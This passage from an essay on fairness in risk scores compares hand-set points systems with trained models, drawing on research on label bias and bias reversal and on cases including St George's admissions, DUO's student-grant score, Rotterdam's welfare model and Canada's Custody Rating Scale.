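The general version of the theorem also applies to many trained models. A decision tree stops splitting when too few cases remain, so it gives some people who differ the same score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also point out that machine learning often favours simpler models to avoid fitting noise. A forest of decision trees that ignores group membership and gives true averages, but overlooks some relevant difference between people, can therefore be improved in the same sense as a five-line table. The theorem does not show that the forest is fairer than the table.

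Using the improved score may also be illegal. In the example, the college has to look at group membership to give special treatment to strong essays from D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that D might be a region or a type of school, which admissions offices already take into account, and that lawmakers who forbid using group membership should know the ban's drawbacks.

The theorems also require more than a lower average in D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which A's average value is 0.182 and D's is 0.174. Yet D averages 0.825 and A 0.72 among applicants who have a certain important feature, and D is also slightly ahead among those without it. D's overall average is lower only because a smaller share of its members have the feature, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A score that used only this feature would give a college that cares about quality a reason to prefer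 D.

In practice, the most important assumption is that someone knows the true value. The college in the example can tell what an essay is worth, but a court or a hospital often has only a label in place of the true value.

### When an extra input does harm

If the label is biased, more information can make a score worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) explain this with arrests and neighbourhoods in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer crimes there to build up such a record. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again.

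An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose half of all crimes lead to an arrest in a heavily policed district and a fifth in a lightly policed one, and the average offender in each commits five crimes a year. One person in each district was arrested twice last year, so the first committed about four crimes and the second about ten. People's behaviour tends to drift back towards the average. If each moves halfway, they will commit 4.5 and 7.5 crimes this year and can expect 2.25 and 1.5 arrests. A model trained on arrests and given the district will rank the first person as the greater risk, although the second commits more crimes. Without the district, the model would at least rank them equally.

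Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turned this into a general condition. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, X the inputs already in the model and Z the extra input. If the prediction depends on Z in a straight line, the model without Z predicts Y at least as well, and usually better, whenever

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

In words, among people who are alike on the other inputs, Z goes up with the label but down with the truth, or the reverse. Adding Z spreads the predictions out. This would reduce error if the extra spread followed the truth, but here it moves the opposite way and increases error. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, the usual advice to add more inputs holds.

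Nobody can check the sign for Y without observing Y. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore had to simulate the true crimes when they compared two models using 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. One model used age and earlier arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The model without location did better when they assumed that people arrested in such areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record. The model with location did better when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

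Their evidence from healthcare is firmer, because the data include a measure of health as well as of spending. They returned to the programme described earlier, in which a score trained on costs underestimated the needs of Black patients. They used a synthetic copy of the data, which protects patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict costs, one with all 150 inputs and one with the 128 that remained after removing past costs and demographic facts. They then checked how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs found more of these very ill patients and enrolled more Black patients.

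This does not contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who assume that the true value is available. Nor does it show that short tables are safer, since a model with 128 inputs is not a short table. Leaving out particular inputs for a reason is what helped. A person choosing five facts can do the same, but can also include the neighbourhood and leave out the facts that would have corrected for it.

### Whether biased records make a biased score

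A model trained on the decisions of prejudiced people may or may not be prejudiced too, depending on what it learns to predict. Rambachan and Roth (2020) show this in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, contrary to the common belief that such a model will be prejudiced. They consider records that include outcomes only for people someone has already chosen. Police records, for instance, show who carried contraband only among the people officers searched.

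Suppose officers meet 100 Black and 100 white pedestrians who look identical in the written records. In each group, 50 people act nervously, which the officers notice but do not write down. In both groups, 20% of the nervous people and 4% of the calm people carry contraband, so the true rate is 12%. Fair officers search only nervous people, while biased officers search every Black person but only the nervous white people. Three models trained on the resulting records would learn the following rates.

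| What the model predicts | Fair officers: Black / white | Biased officers: Black / white |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 20% / 20% | 12% / 20% |
| Being searched, among everyone | 50% / 50% | 100% / 50% |
| Contraband found, counting everyone not searched as having none | 10% / 10% | 12% / 10% |

In the first row, the officers' bias makes the model *more* favourable to Black pedestrians. The biased officers searched many calm Black people and seldom found anything, which lowered the recorded success rate for searches of Black people. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. It also occurs in hiring: if a prejudiced manager hires only outstanding Black applicants, a model trained on employees' performance will rate Black applicants highly. In the other two rows, the model inherits the bias. The last row involves the same mistake as the student example, where the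 agency treated students it had never inspected as honest.

Bias reversal depends on several conditions. The officers must be acting on informative evidence that the records leave out. The student example doesn't meet this condition, because the official used only two recorded facts. The recorded outcome must also be accurate, which it isn't if officers plant or overlook evidence. And the model must be able to use race or infer it from other inputs; otherwise the effect can go in either direction. Even when these conditions hold, the result isn't necessarily fair. In the pedestrian example, the model estimates the risk for white pedestrians at 20% when it is actually 12%.

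Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of more than 350,000 searches by New York police between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as the unrecorded information, then selectively deleted searches to imitate officers with different amounts of bias. As the simulated bias against Black people grew, a model that predicted contraband among people searched placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while the other two kinds of model placed more there. Because the biased decisions were simulated, the test shows that the mechanism works with realistic data but doesn't show how often it occurs.

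People who set points by hand from the same records face the same choice. An analyst who compares success rates among people searched may unknowingly reverse the officers' bias, while one who sets points based on the kind of person the officers usually search, as in judgmental bootstrapping, will copy it.

### Why the exact points often matter little

Fitting a score to data also changes how much each input counts. But equal weights beat fitted ones in the Oregon study described earlier, and Dawes reported a similar result from Illinois. There, 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten facts, including test scores and ratings by peers. Their predictions correlated .33 with the actual grades. A regression reached .57 on students outside the data used to fit it, and equal weights reached .60. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan also drew 10,000 sets of weights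 at random, fixing in advance only whether each fact counted for or against a student. Predictions made with these weights correlated .51 with the actual grades on average.

Fitted weights predict better than equal weights when there are enough data. In a study that used 11 personality test scores to tell psychosis from neurosis in 861 psychiatric patients, regression reached .46, against .34 for equal weights. That study had 78 patients for each input, while the study of grades had nine students for each. Dawes estimated that fitted weights start to do better at about 15 or 20 cases per input. A tax office or a large lender has far more than that, so the argument for equal weights is strongest for small organisations and rare outcomes.

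Dawes explained the results by what he called a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions. If two inputs are unrelated and on the same scale, a score that adds them with the first doubled still correlates .80 with a score that doubles the second instead.

If hand-set and fitted points rank people in nearly the same order, they should also produce similar disparities between groups, so replacing an official's points with fitted ones for the same inputs will often change those disparities little. But two sets of points that predict equally well can still produce considerably different disparities.

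Suppose two facts contribute equally to the risk of default and are unrelated to each other within each of two groups. The groups are alike on the first fact, but the second group is riskier on the second fact by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. Equal weights are best here. Doubling the weight on either fact makes the score slightly less accurate, and the loss within each group is the same whichever weight is doubled. Now assume that both facts follow a bell curve and that each score flags 20% of the first group. With equal weights, the score flags 45% of the second group. Doubling the weight on the first fact lowers this to 35%, and doubling the weight on the second raises it to 52%. A designer who compared the two unequally weighted scores only on how well they predict within each group would see no difference between them.

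## Two systems written by hand, and a trained one beside them

Most of the disparities described so far came from invented examples or simulations. The rules for a few real scores have become public, making it possible to trace a disparity to particular points and to the people who chose them.

### A program that copied the selectors

In the early 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 2,000 applicants a year and rejected about three-quarters of them without an interview. Roughly 70% of those interviewed got an offer, so the first sift decided most people's chances. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the selectors, thought a computer could do this work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues read the applications and then wrote a program to mimic them. He wanted to save time and hoped a program would be more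 consistent than busy doctors.

According to the editorial *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), Franglen wrote the program after carefully analysing the selectors' choices, and further changes brought its results to a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings by 1979. That year, the computer and the selectors both assessed the applicants so that the school could compare the results. By 1982, the computer was doing all the initial selection.

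The application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". The Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's Race Relations Act, later investigated. According to IEEE Spectrum, it found that a non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, and that being a woman lowered it by three on average.

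A test by one of the school's own lecturers gives matching figures. In November 1986 Joe Collier, who had worked on discrimination for years, walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was running the program. As Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, he asked Evans to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man, and the score was 19. He then asked for the same applicant as a non-white woman, and it was 37. Evans explained that the school would interview the first and reject the second. The difference of 18 is what 15 and three add up to. (IEEE Spectrum describes the points as deductions, whereas on Collier's account a higher score was worse. The effect on the applicant is the same.)

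Only the applicant's sex and race had changed, so nobody needed to argue about proxies or about what the points were meant to predict. The Commission concluded in 1988 that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds.

Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or origin. If interviewers had made offers to those 60 at the usual rate, about 42 of them would have received one.

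It is harder to say whether the program was worse than the people it replaced. Lowry and Macpherson thought it added no new bias and only reflected what was already there. The agreement figure can't establish this. IEEE Spectrum treats it as the share of applicants on whom computer and panel agreed, and on that reading they disagreed on 100 to 200 applicants a year. Even if both would have interviewed the same number, the panel would have interviewed 50 to 100 people whom the computer turned down, which is about as many as the whole estimate of 60. Better evidence for their view is that Franglen took the rules from his colleagues' habits. But even a perfect copy of the panel's average would have changed something, because every applicant with a foreign name now got the same penalty, and none could by chance get a selector who didn't care about the name.

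When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen answered, "It used to be worse." He may have meant the selectors. If he meant the program, somebody had already looked at a penalty, reduced it, and left the rest in place.

Several people knew about the penalties, though the accounts conflict over how many. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential, partly so that Collier would not hear of it. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review in which the reviewers noticed the rules on names and birthplaces, and Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and made little difference. According to Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, the school maintained that it did not know the program used race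 and that nobody raised the point at any review. The Commission's main criticism of the staff was that many did not know what was in the program and that those who did failed to report it.

The makeup of the school's student body did not suggest a problem either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. One reason was clearing, in which British universities fill their remaining places after exam results come out. Younge reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants came through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasians. Students who came through clearing had earned the grades and got their places without the program. Because nobody recorded applicants' race, the school could not compare rejection rates by race, and the Commission recommended adding a question about race to the national application form. The school offered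 places to three people it had rejected.

### Whether St George's was machine learning

Many later accounts describe the program as if it were a trained model. Eticas Foundation's *St. George's Hospital Medical School racial and sexual discrimination* says it was "trained from a sample data set of past screenings", and Boing Boing's *Algorithms in college admissions could make discrimination worse* (2025) describes a program trained on historical admissions data. Marginal Revolution's *Computers which magnify our prejudices* (2013) goes partway towards this description, quoting an account of a "model" whose formulae used historical patterns. Lowry and Macpherson, writing within weeks of the Commission's findings, describe a member of staff who analysed his colleagues' choices and a program that was changed until it matched them. They mention no procedure that set the points automatically.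 Franglen said the rules came from earlier admissions data, so he may have calculated some of them. If he did, the program was closer to a fitted scorecard, though still far from a trained model.

The confusion is easy to understand. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three things an organisation may automate: rules it has written down, the informal judgement of its staff, or the prediction of some outcome. The textbook associates machine learning with the last two. Franglen automated informal judgement but did it by hand, much as the builders of "expert systems" tried to write out a specialist's reasoning rule by rule. Expert systems failed partly because people can't always explain how they decide. Franglen got round this by checking his program against the selectors' decisions.

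Whether the system is called hand-written or trained makes no difference to the rejected applicants. A regression fitted to the same decisions, with the same inputs, would have produced a similar penalty, as the discussion of judgmental bootstrapping suggests.

Whether a system was written by hand or trained matters more for responsibility and repair. Someone wrote a penalty for foreign names into the program and could have removed it in an afternoon. A model trained on the whole application form might have spread the penalty over birthplace, school, hobbies and phrasing, with no single line to delete. According to the textbook, a model trained to copy people's decisions can match them well while relying on criteria that those people never used and would find objectionable.

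A writer who classifies St George's as machine learning also skews the comparison between hand-designed and trained scores, by counting one of the best-documented discriminatory points systems as a trained model.

### DUO's points for Dutch students

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, had no field for race or origin in its score. Between 2012 and 2023 it scored more than 350,000 students who had claimed a grant for living away from their parents, in order to decide whose address to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* prints the whole formula:

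score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of course. It is 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ depends on the student's age and distance from the parents' address. It ranges from 5 for a student over 24 who lives more than 50 kilometres away to 120 for a student of 18 or under in the parents' own postcode. R₃ adds up to 30 points for some students aged 21 or more, depending on their age when they registered at a separate address. The following scores are for a student aged 19 or 20, who gets no points from R₃.

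| Distance from parents | Lower vocational | Higher vocational | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | 132 | 121 | 110 | 88 |
| 2–5 km | 90 | 83 | 75 | 60 |
| 5–10 km | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| 10–20 km | 48 | 44 | 40 | 32 |
| 20–50 km | 30 | 28 | 25 | 20 |

The scale ran from 0 to 180, although no combination in the published tables exceeds 144. A score of 80 or more meant very high risk, 60 to 79 high, 40 to 59 average, 20 to 39 low and 1 to 19 very low. Zero meant the risk was unknown, for example because DUO did not know the distance. The auditors treated the top two bands, 60 points and above, as "high risk". A 19-year-old living seven kilometres from home was therefore high risk on any vocational or professional course, but not at university.

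These numbers were not based on a study of fraud. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that the criteria rested on "experience and common sense" and lacked objective justification, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, a summary of the decision. It held that DUO had therefore processed students' data without a valid legal basis. This finding is more damaging than an unequal flag rate alone, because it left DUO without a justification for its rule.

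In a first audit, the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit compared the scores with aggregated figures on students' origins from the national statistics office. The second audit, reported in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether a computer could find the disadvantaged students without data on anyone's origin. Auditors often lack such data because privacy law restricts its collection.

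The method begins with all students in one cluster. At each step it takes the cluster whose high-risk ratings vary most and splits it in two, grouping students with similar courses, ages and distances. It keeps the split only if both parts are large enough and at least one has a high-risk rate no lower than before. The auditors formed the clusters on 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%, because a program that searches for uneven groups will find some by chance. They waited until after this to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. The estimates came from national figures for each of the 160 combinations of course, age and distance.

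These were the results for the 214,599 students who had a usable score in 2014.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from home | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly higher professional students | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, nearer home | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The 2019 data gave two clusters. In the first, 46% of students were at high risk and an estimated 36% came from non-European backgrounds, compared with 17% and an estimated 14% in the second. The pattern held even though the population was quite different, since new students at universities and professional colleges no longer got the grant by then.

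The clusters and the score use the same three facts, so a method designed to detect uneven ratings was almost bound to find the differences in the high-risk column. The main finding is that the last column rises with the high-risk column. The 50% and 3% figures do not measure the gap between students of different origins, since most students even in the worst-affected cluster had a Dutch or European background.

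The table allows a rough estimate of that gap. If students of both backgrounds were equally likely to be rated high-risk within each cluster, then about 28% of all students with a non-European background were rated high-risk, compared with 18% of the rest. The true difference was probably larger, because even within a cluster, the students who lived closest to their parents probably had more points and more often had a non-European background.

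Students aged 23 and over were more likely than younger ones to have a non-European background, but they got fewer points at every distance. On the whole, the points for age therefore probably reduced a disparity that the points for course and distance created. The exception was the youngest students living within a kilometre of their parents, who got very high scores and were disproportionately of non-European origin.

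Neither column shows how many honest students DUO flagged. DUO had investigation results for only 3,179 students, so the auditors could not calculate false positive rates for the population. Living near one's parents may be related to fraud, but DUO never found out whether it is.

After scoring, DUO's staff picked students for investigation by following work instructions based on the risk bands, and they checked about 21,500 people between 2013 and 2022. This manual selection can add or remove bias, and the clusters don't cover it. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* therefore describes the score as contributing to the discrimination, not as its only cause.

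In 2024 the education minister apologised on behalf of the government and announced a 61 million euro compensation plan. The auditors list the European Union's AI Act among the laws that prohibit such profiling, but that does not settle whether the Act covers a hand-written formula.

### Rotterdam's trained model

About 30,000 Rotterdam residents are on welfare, and from 2017 to 2021 the city used a trained model to choose some of them for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years asking authorities across Europe how such systems work. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over the model itself. The city refused to release the training data but sent charts of every variable, and the reporters found that the charts' source code contained the individual records, without names.

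The city had built the model with the consultancy Accenture. It takes 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, length of relationships, financial problems, roughly 20 facts about language, and caseworkers' comments on things such as a person's appearance. It was trained by gradient boosting, in which a program builds decision trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to reduce the errors of those before it. The model has 500 trees, each with up to nine yes-or-no questions, and their results are combined into a score between 0 and 1. The training data came from earlier investigations, labelled by whether they had found a breach of the rules, including an accidental one. The city then ranked its welfare recipients by score and investigated those at the top, on average about 1,000 people a year.

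Lighthouse Reports tested the model in two ways, counting the top 10% of scores as high risk. The first test compared real groups, such as the women and the men in the training data. For the second, the reporters made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. This second test applied the method Collier used at St George's to thousands of people at once.

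The two tests can give quite different results. In the real records, parents were over-represented among the high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the disparity came through other facts that go with being a parent. Women's average score, by contrast, was higher than men's by about 0.01 in the real records and by almost 0.02 when only gender changed, so other facts about women's lives partly offset a penalty for being female. With everything else equal, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be scored as high risk.

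Language had a larger effect. The same people were about 2.2 times as likely to be rated high risk if their Dutch was poor than if it was good. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has concluded that selecting people as high risk based on language is indirect discrimination by origin. Language is an imperfect proxy for origin, since some people born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly. Nationally, however, 51% of people on municipal benefits have a non-Western migration background.

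The penalties added up. When the reporters gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, more than 26% were rated high risk, over five times the share when they gave everyone those of a single Dutch man.

The city got rather little in return. It estimated in its own evaluation that the model was 50% better than choosing people at random. Among recipients the city had picked at random, 21% had broken some rule, so the model would find about 32 breaches in 100 investigations, compared with 21 under random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the performance curve for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems only a little too harsh if the city's figure is right.

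The experiment has limits. Lighthouse Reports never received the labels, so it could not check whether women or people with poor Dutch had broken the rules more often, or calculate false positive rates or calibration. About half the people in the training data had a recorded breach, far more than among recipients in general. Some of the altered records may also have described unrealistic people, such as a 65-year-old with a toddler. The city retrained the model every year, so the results apply to the version it used in 2020 and 2021.

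Rotterdam accepted the findings. The city said its own tests had already shown bias it could not eliminate, and that it had changed the variables four times before giving up on the model in 2021.

### How the two Dutch scores compare

The worst-affected DUO cluster had about 17 times the high-risk rate of the least affected, and the migrant mother in Rotterdam had about five times that of the single Dutch man. Both ratios compare extremes that somebody picked out, so they don't show that the written score was three times as unfair as the trained model.

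| | DUO | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Course, age and distance, with a small adjustment | 315 |
| Origin of the weights | "Experience and common sense" | 500 trees fitted to past investigations |
| Share at high risk | About 20% | 10% |
| Disparity closest to ethnic origin | About 1.5 to 1, estimated by migration background | About 2.2 to 1, by command of Dutch |
| Years in use | 2012–2023 | 2017–2021 |

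DUO's ratio of 1.5 and Rotterdam's of 2.2 are more comparable. The trained model's ratio is higher, but the two still measure different things. Rotterdam's is for language with everything else held fixed, while DUO's is for background with nothing held fixed and is probably too low. The cut-offs also differ. If DUO's scores followed a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a stricter cut-off that flagged 10% of students would raise its ratio from 1.5 to about 1.7. The figures do support the conclusion that a table with three main inputs produced a disparity of the same general order as a model with 315.

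The two systems used different techniques, but the sources of their disparities overlapped. In both, officials decided which facts to collect, and some of those facts were closely tied to origin. In Rotterdam, for example, somebody chose to include about 20 measures of language. The systems differed in how each fact got its weight. Both rated young people as riskier, but DUO's officials assumed this, while Rotterdam's model derived it from records in which only 52 people were under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Age was still by far the model's most important input. Risk also fell with age among the older groups, so the pattern did not depend on those 52 people alone, but for the youngest recipients the city's data were hardly a better basis than common sense.

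Training also introduced a problem that DUO's table could not have had. Rotterdam's records mixed random checks with tip-offs, the model's own earlier selections, and "theme" investigations of, say, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports explains how this mix can skew a model even if no investigator is prejudiced. If tip-offs uncover more breaches than theme investigations, and more women than men enter the data through tip-offs, the model will associate being a woman with fraud, although the difference comes only from how the city found its cases. The city at least avoided the error in the student example, since it trained only on people it had investigated.

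How soon the bias in these systems came to light seems to have depended more on whether anybody tested the outputs and was willing to act than on how simple the rules were, though three cases are too few to show whether this holds generally. DUO's formula fits on a page, but it ran for more than ten years before anyone established its effect on students of non-European origin. As in the student example, nobody could have read that effect off the table, and the agency held no data on origin. At St George's, the penalty for race was visible in the program, and some people who saw it kept quiet. Rotterdam's model was much harder to read, yet the city found bias in it within about four years. The city had also written code to check whether some groups were over-represented among the high scorers, but admitted it had never used it.

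The three cases also came to attention because they went wrong. They show that a hand-designed score can discriminate seriously and for years, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the points tables that treat groups fairly or the unfair ones that have escaped notice. The chair of the Dutch data protection authority has said that discriminatory rule-based algorithms are "around every corner" in the country's executive agencies. Although this is an impression rather than a count, it suggests that DUO was not an isolated case.

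Publicity may distort the comparison further. Suppose a country uses 900 hand-written scores and 100 trained models, and a tenth of each treat some group badly. If reporters are more interested in AI, and expose half of the bad models but only one in 30 of the bad scores, the public will hear about five models and three scores. Trained models will seem to be the main danger, even though both kinds have the same failure rate and there are nine times as many bad hand-written scores in use.

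## Audits of points-based scores in policing, prisons and parole

Official audits and validation studies are a less selective source of evidence than scandals, since some examine a score simply because it is in use. Criminal justice has more such studies than most fields, and they go back almost as far as scoring does.

### Burgess's parole table

Burgess built his parole table of 1928 from the records of 3,000 men released from three Illinois prisons. He sorted the men on 21 factors and worked out how often the men in each category broke their parole. A prisoner then got one point for every factor on which his category had done better than average. The records therefore decided which answers earned a point, but Burgess decided that every point was worth the same. In his figures, fewer than 2% of the men with 16 points or more broke parole, compared with about three-quarters of those with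 four or fewer. (He was counting the same men he had used to build the table, which flatters any score.)

Several of the factors recorded a man's origin or social standing, including his father's nationality, the type of neighbourhood he came from, whether he was a resident or a transient when arrested, his work record and his "social type". The social types included hobo, ne'er-do-well, farm boy and recent immigrant, so a man could lose a point because of somebody's opinion of him.

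Equal weights probably made this worse. If each category had an above-average violation rate, a recent immigrant who moved from town to town for work lost a point each for his father's nationality, his social type, his neighbourhood and being a transient. Because these facts overlap heavily, a regression would tend to divide one penalty among them, whereas Burgess's method applied the full penalty four times. Some of the difference between groups may also have come from supervision. If parole officers watched immigrants more closely, they would have caught more violations, and any score built on those records would have reflected that.

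### How Canada's Custody Rating Scale assigns points

Canada's federal prisons hold people sentenced to two years or more. On admission, staff score each person on the Custody Rating Scale, which helps decide whether they go to a minimum-, medium- or maximum-security prison. The decision affects their living conditions, and people who start in minimum security are also more likely to get parole when they first become eligible.

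The scale is only partly hand-designed. According to Luciani, Motiuk and Nafekh (1996), in *An Operational Review of the Custody Rating Scale*, most of the points came from a 1987 sample of federal prisoners, while officials set some of the others as a matter of policy. For example, the prison service weighted offence severity so that nobody serving a life sentence would start in minimum security.

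The designers chose the cut-offs more to send set shares of prisoners to each security level than to mark any particular level of danger. They aimed for 15% in minimum security, 73% in medium and 12% in maximum. By 1995 the scale was instead producing 27%, 68% and 5%. Luciani and colleagues recommended new cut-offs that would give 20%, 70% and 10%, which would have doubled the share of prisoners rated maximum even if the prisoners themselves stayed the same.

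The scale has two parts, Institutional Adjustment and Security Risk, and the part that gives the higher security level decides the rating. These are some of the points in the 1996 version.

| Fact about the prisoner | Institutional Adjustment | Security Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 | 10 | 30 |
| Aged 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Aged 35 or over | 0 | 0 |
| "Average" street stability | 16 | 5 |
| "Below average" street stability | 32 | 10 |
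| Serious incident in custody before placement | 40 | – |
| More than 15 earlier convictions | – | 15 |
| Serious or major current offence | – | 36 |
| Sentence of four years or less | – | 5 |

The Custody Rating Scale gives a lot of weight to youth. A 25-year-old man with no earlier convictions, average street stability and a three-year sentence for a serious offence gets 76 points for Security Risk (30 + 36 + 5 + 5). A 35-year-old with the same offence, sentence and stability but 16 earlier convictions gets 61, assuming he has never been on parole or other early release. The top of the minimum-security range is now 63, according to *Validation of the Custody Rating Scale for Black Men Offenders* (McKendy, Woodard and Keown, 2023). On these points, the scale would therefore recommend minimum security for the man with 16 earlier convictions and medium security for the man with none.

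"Street stability", roughly how settled a person's life was outside prison, counts in both parts and depends on staff judgement. It is a milder, later version of Burgess's social types.

In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a prison service official told a parliamentary committee that the service relies on age and criminal record because staff don't know new arrivals well enough on the first day to assess much else. The official said the service had tried and failed to make the scale more accurate for women.

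### What the Auditor General found

The Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022) examined where Correctional Service Canada placed people admitted between April 2018 and December 2021. Its results include those for the three largest groups of men.

| | Admissions | Minimum | Medium | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 6,831 | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| Indigenous men | 3,880 | 19% | 70% | 11% |
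| Black men | 1,134 | 23% | 62% | 15% |

Indigenous and Black men made up 37% of the men admitted but 51% of those who started in maximum security. Among women, 8% of Indigenous prisoners started there, compared with 2% of white prisoners. The Auditor General pointed to the weight the scale gives to age and earlier convictions, because Indigenous and Black prisoners are younger on average. The service had last validated the scale in 2012 and had never validated it for Black prisoners.

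These figures are for final placements, though, and staff had overridden the scale in 30% of assessments. Among prisoners scored as minimum security, staff moved 46% of Indigenous men to a higher level, compared with 33% of other men, and 53% of Indigenous women, compared with 27% of other women. The Auditor General read 20 files in which staff had moved an Indigenous prisoner to a higher level. Policy required staff to consider whether culturally appropriate options could reduce the person's risk, but none of the 20 files showed that they had.

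For Black prisoners, by contrast, most overrides lowered the security level. McKendy and colleagues studied 1,813 Black men who began new sentences between 2013 and 2019. The scale rated 24% of them as maximum security, but staff placed only 17% at that level. Staff judgement therefore reduced the disparity for Black prisoners and increased it for another group, so replacing the scale with staff judgement would have had mixed effects.

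The 1996 review shows a different pattern for Indigenous prisoners. The scale rated 8.2% of them as maximum security, compared with 5.1% of all men. Staff removed this gap by placing 8.2% of Indigenous prisoners and 8.3% of all men in maximum security. However, only 37 Indigenous prisoners were in that category, and a gap remained in minimum security, which held 15% of Indigenous prisoners and 24% of all men.

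### Whether the scale exaggerates risk

After the audit, the Correctional Service of Canada agreed to validate the scale for Black men, according to its *Initial custody placements of federally sentenced black men* (2022). McKendy and colleagues did this by checking which men were later involved in a recorded incident in prison. The service's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023) did the same for Indigenous men, and its *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Men Offenders* did so for men in general. The table gives the share of men on new sentences who had at least one incident.

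| Rating on the scale | Minimum | Medium | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 35% | 64% | 91% |
| Indigenous men | 39% | 68% | 93% |
| Black men | 41% | 68% | 92% |

Measured against recorded incidents, the Custody Rating Scale is close to calibrated for men, though it slightly underestimates the risk from Indigenous and Black men. Black men rated maximum had about as many incidents as other men with that rating, and at the lower levels they had slightly more. They would have had fewer if the scale exaggerated their risk. Among women, 55% of Indigenous prisoners rated minimum had an incident, according to the Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Women Offenders*.

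This is evidence against the simplest charge of bias, but it depends on a poor label. McKendy and colleagues counted a man as involved in an incident whether he instigated it or was its victim, so a prisoner who was attacked counts as a correct prediction of trouble. They also counted incidents over the whole sentence. Prisoners with longer sentences have more time to be involved in an incident, and sentence length is an input to the scale, so the scale would have looked somewhat predictive even if those prisoners behaved no worse from day to day.

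Prison staff also write the incident reports. Of the 429 Black men whom the scale rated maximum, 410 scored high enough for that rating on Institutional Adjustment alone, which is almost impossible under the 1996 points without an earlier incident in custody. Most of these ratings therefore depend on staff reports, and the validation study checks them against more staff reports. If officers write up Black prisoners more readily than white prisoners for the same behaviour, both the score and the measured outcome rise, and the scale passes validation despite the bias.

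Another possible objection is that the ratings are self-fulfilling, because a high rating sends people to harsher prisons where trouble is more common. This is probably not the full explanation, because in the 1996 data the rating predicted incidents even among people held at the same security level. Among prisoners whom staff had placed in medium security, 60% of those rated maximum had an incident, compared with 37% of those rated medium and 19% of those rated minimum.

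The service's main measure of accuracy is the chance that a person who had an incident had a higher rating than a person who didn't, with ties counting as half. It was 0.70 for Black men, Indigenous men and men in general. The measure compares people only within a group. If the service added 20 points to every Black man's total, their order would stay the same, and so would the measure when calculated on the totals. The table of incident rates is therefore much better evidence about bias than the three matching accuracy figures.

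The scale remains contested. Indigenous Watchdog describes a class action on behalf of tens of thousands of prisoners, and an investigation by the Globe and Mail newspaper that found the ratings biased against female prisoners and those from racial minorities. In 2022 the Correctional Service of Canada was developing a new risk assessment process with Indigenous peoples. But the section on security classification in its latest briefing for parliament, *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security* (2026), announces no replacement and describes the same mixture of assessment tools and professional judgement.

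### Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He did not challenge the Custody Rating Scale, though staff used results from the disputed tools when setting his security level. The developers of the five tools had built and tested them on mostly non-Indigenous people. Stephen Hart, a psychologist, testified that the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, but he could not say whether the difference was slight or profound.

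In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Ewert won because seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges held that the service had broken its legal duty to take "all reasonable steps" to make its information about prisoners accurate. This ground is narrower than many accounts of the case suggest. The service had known about the concern since 2000 and could have done the research, but it had done none and kept using the tools.

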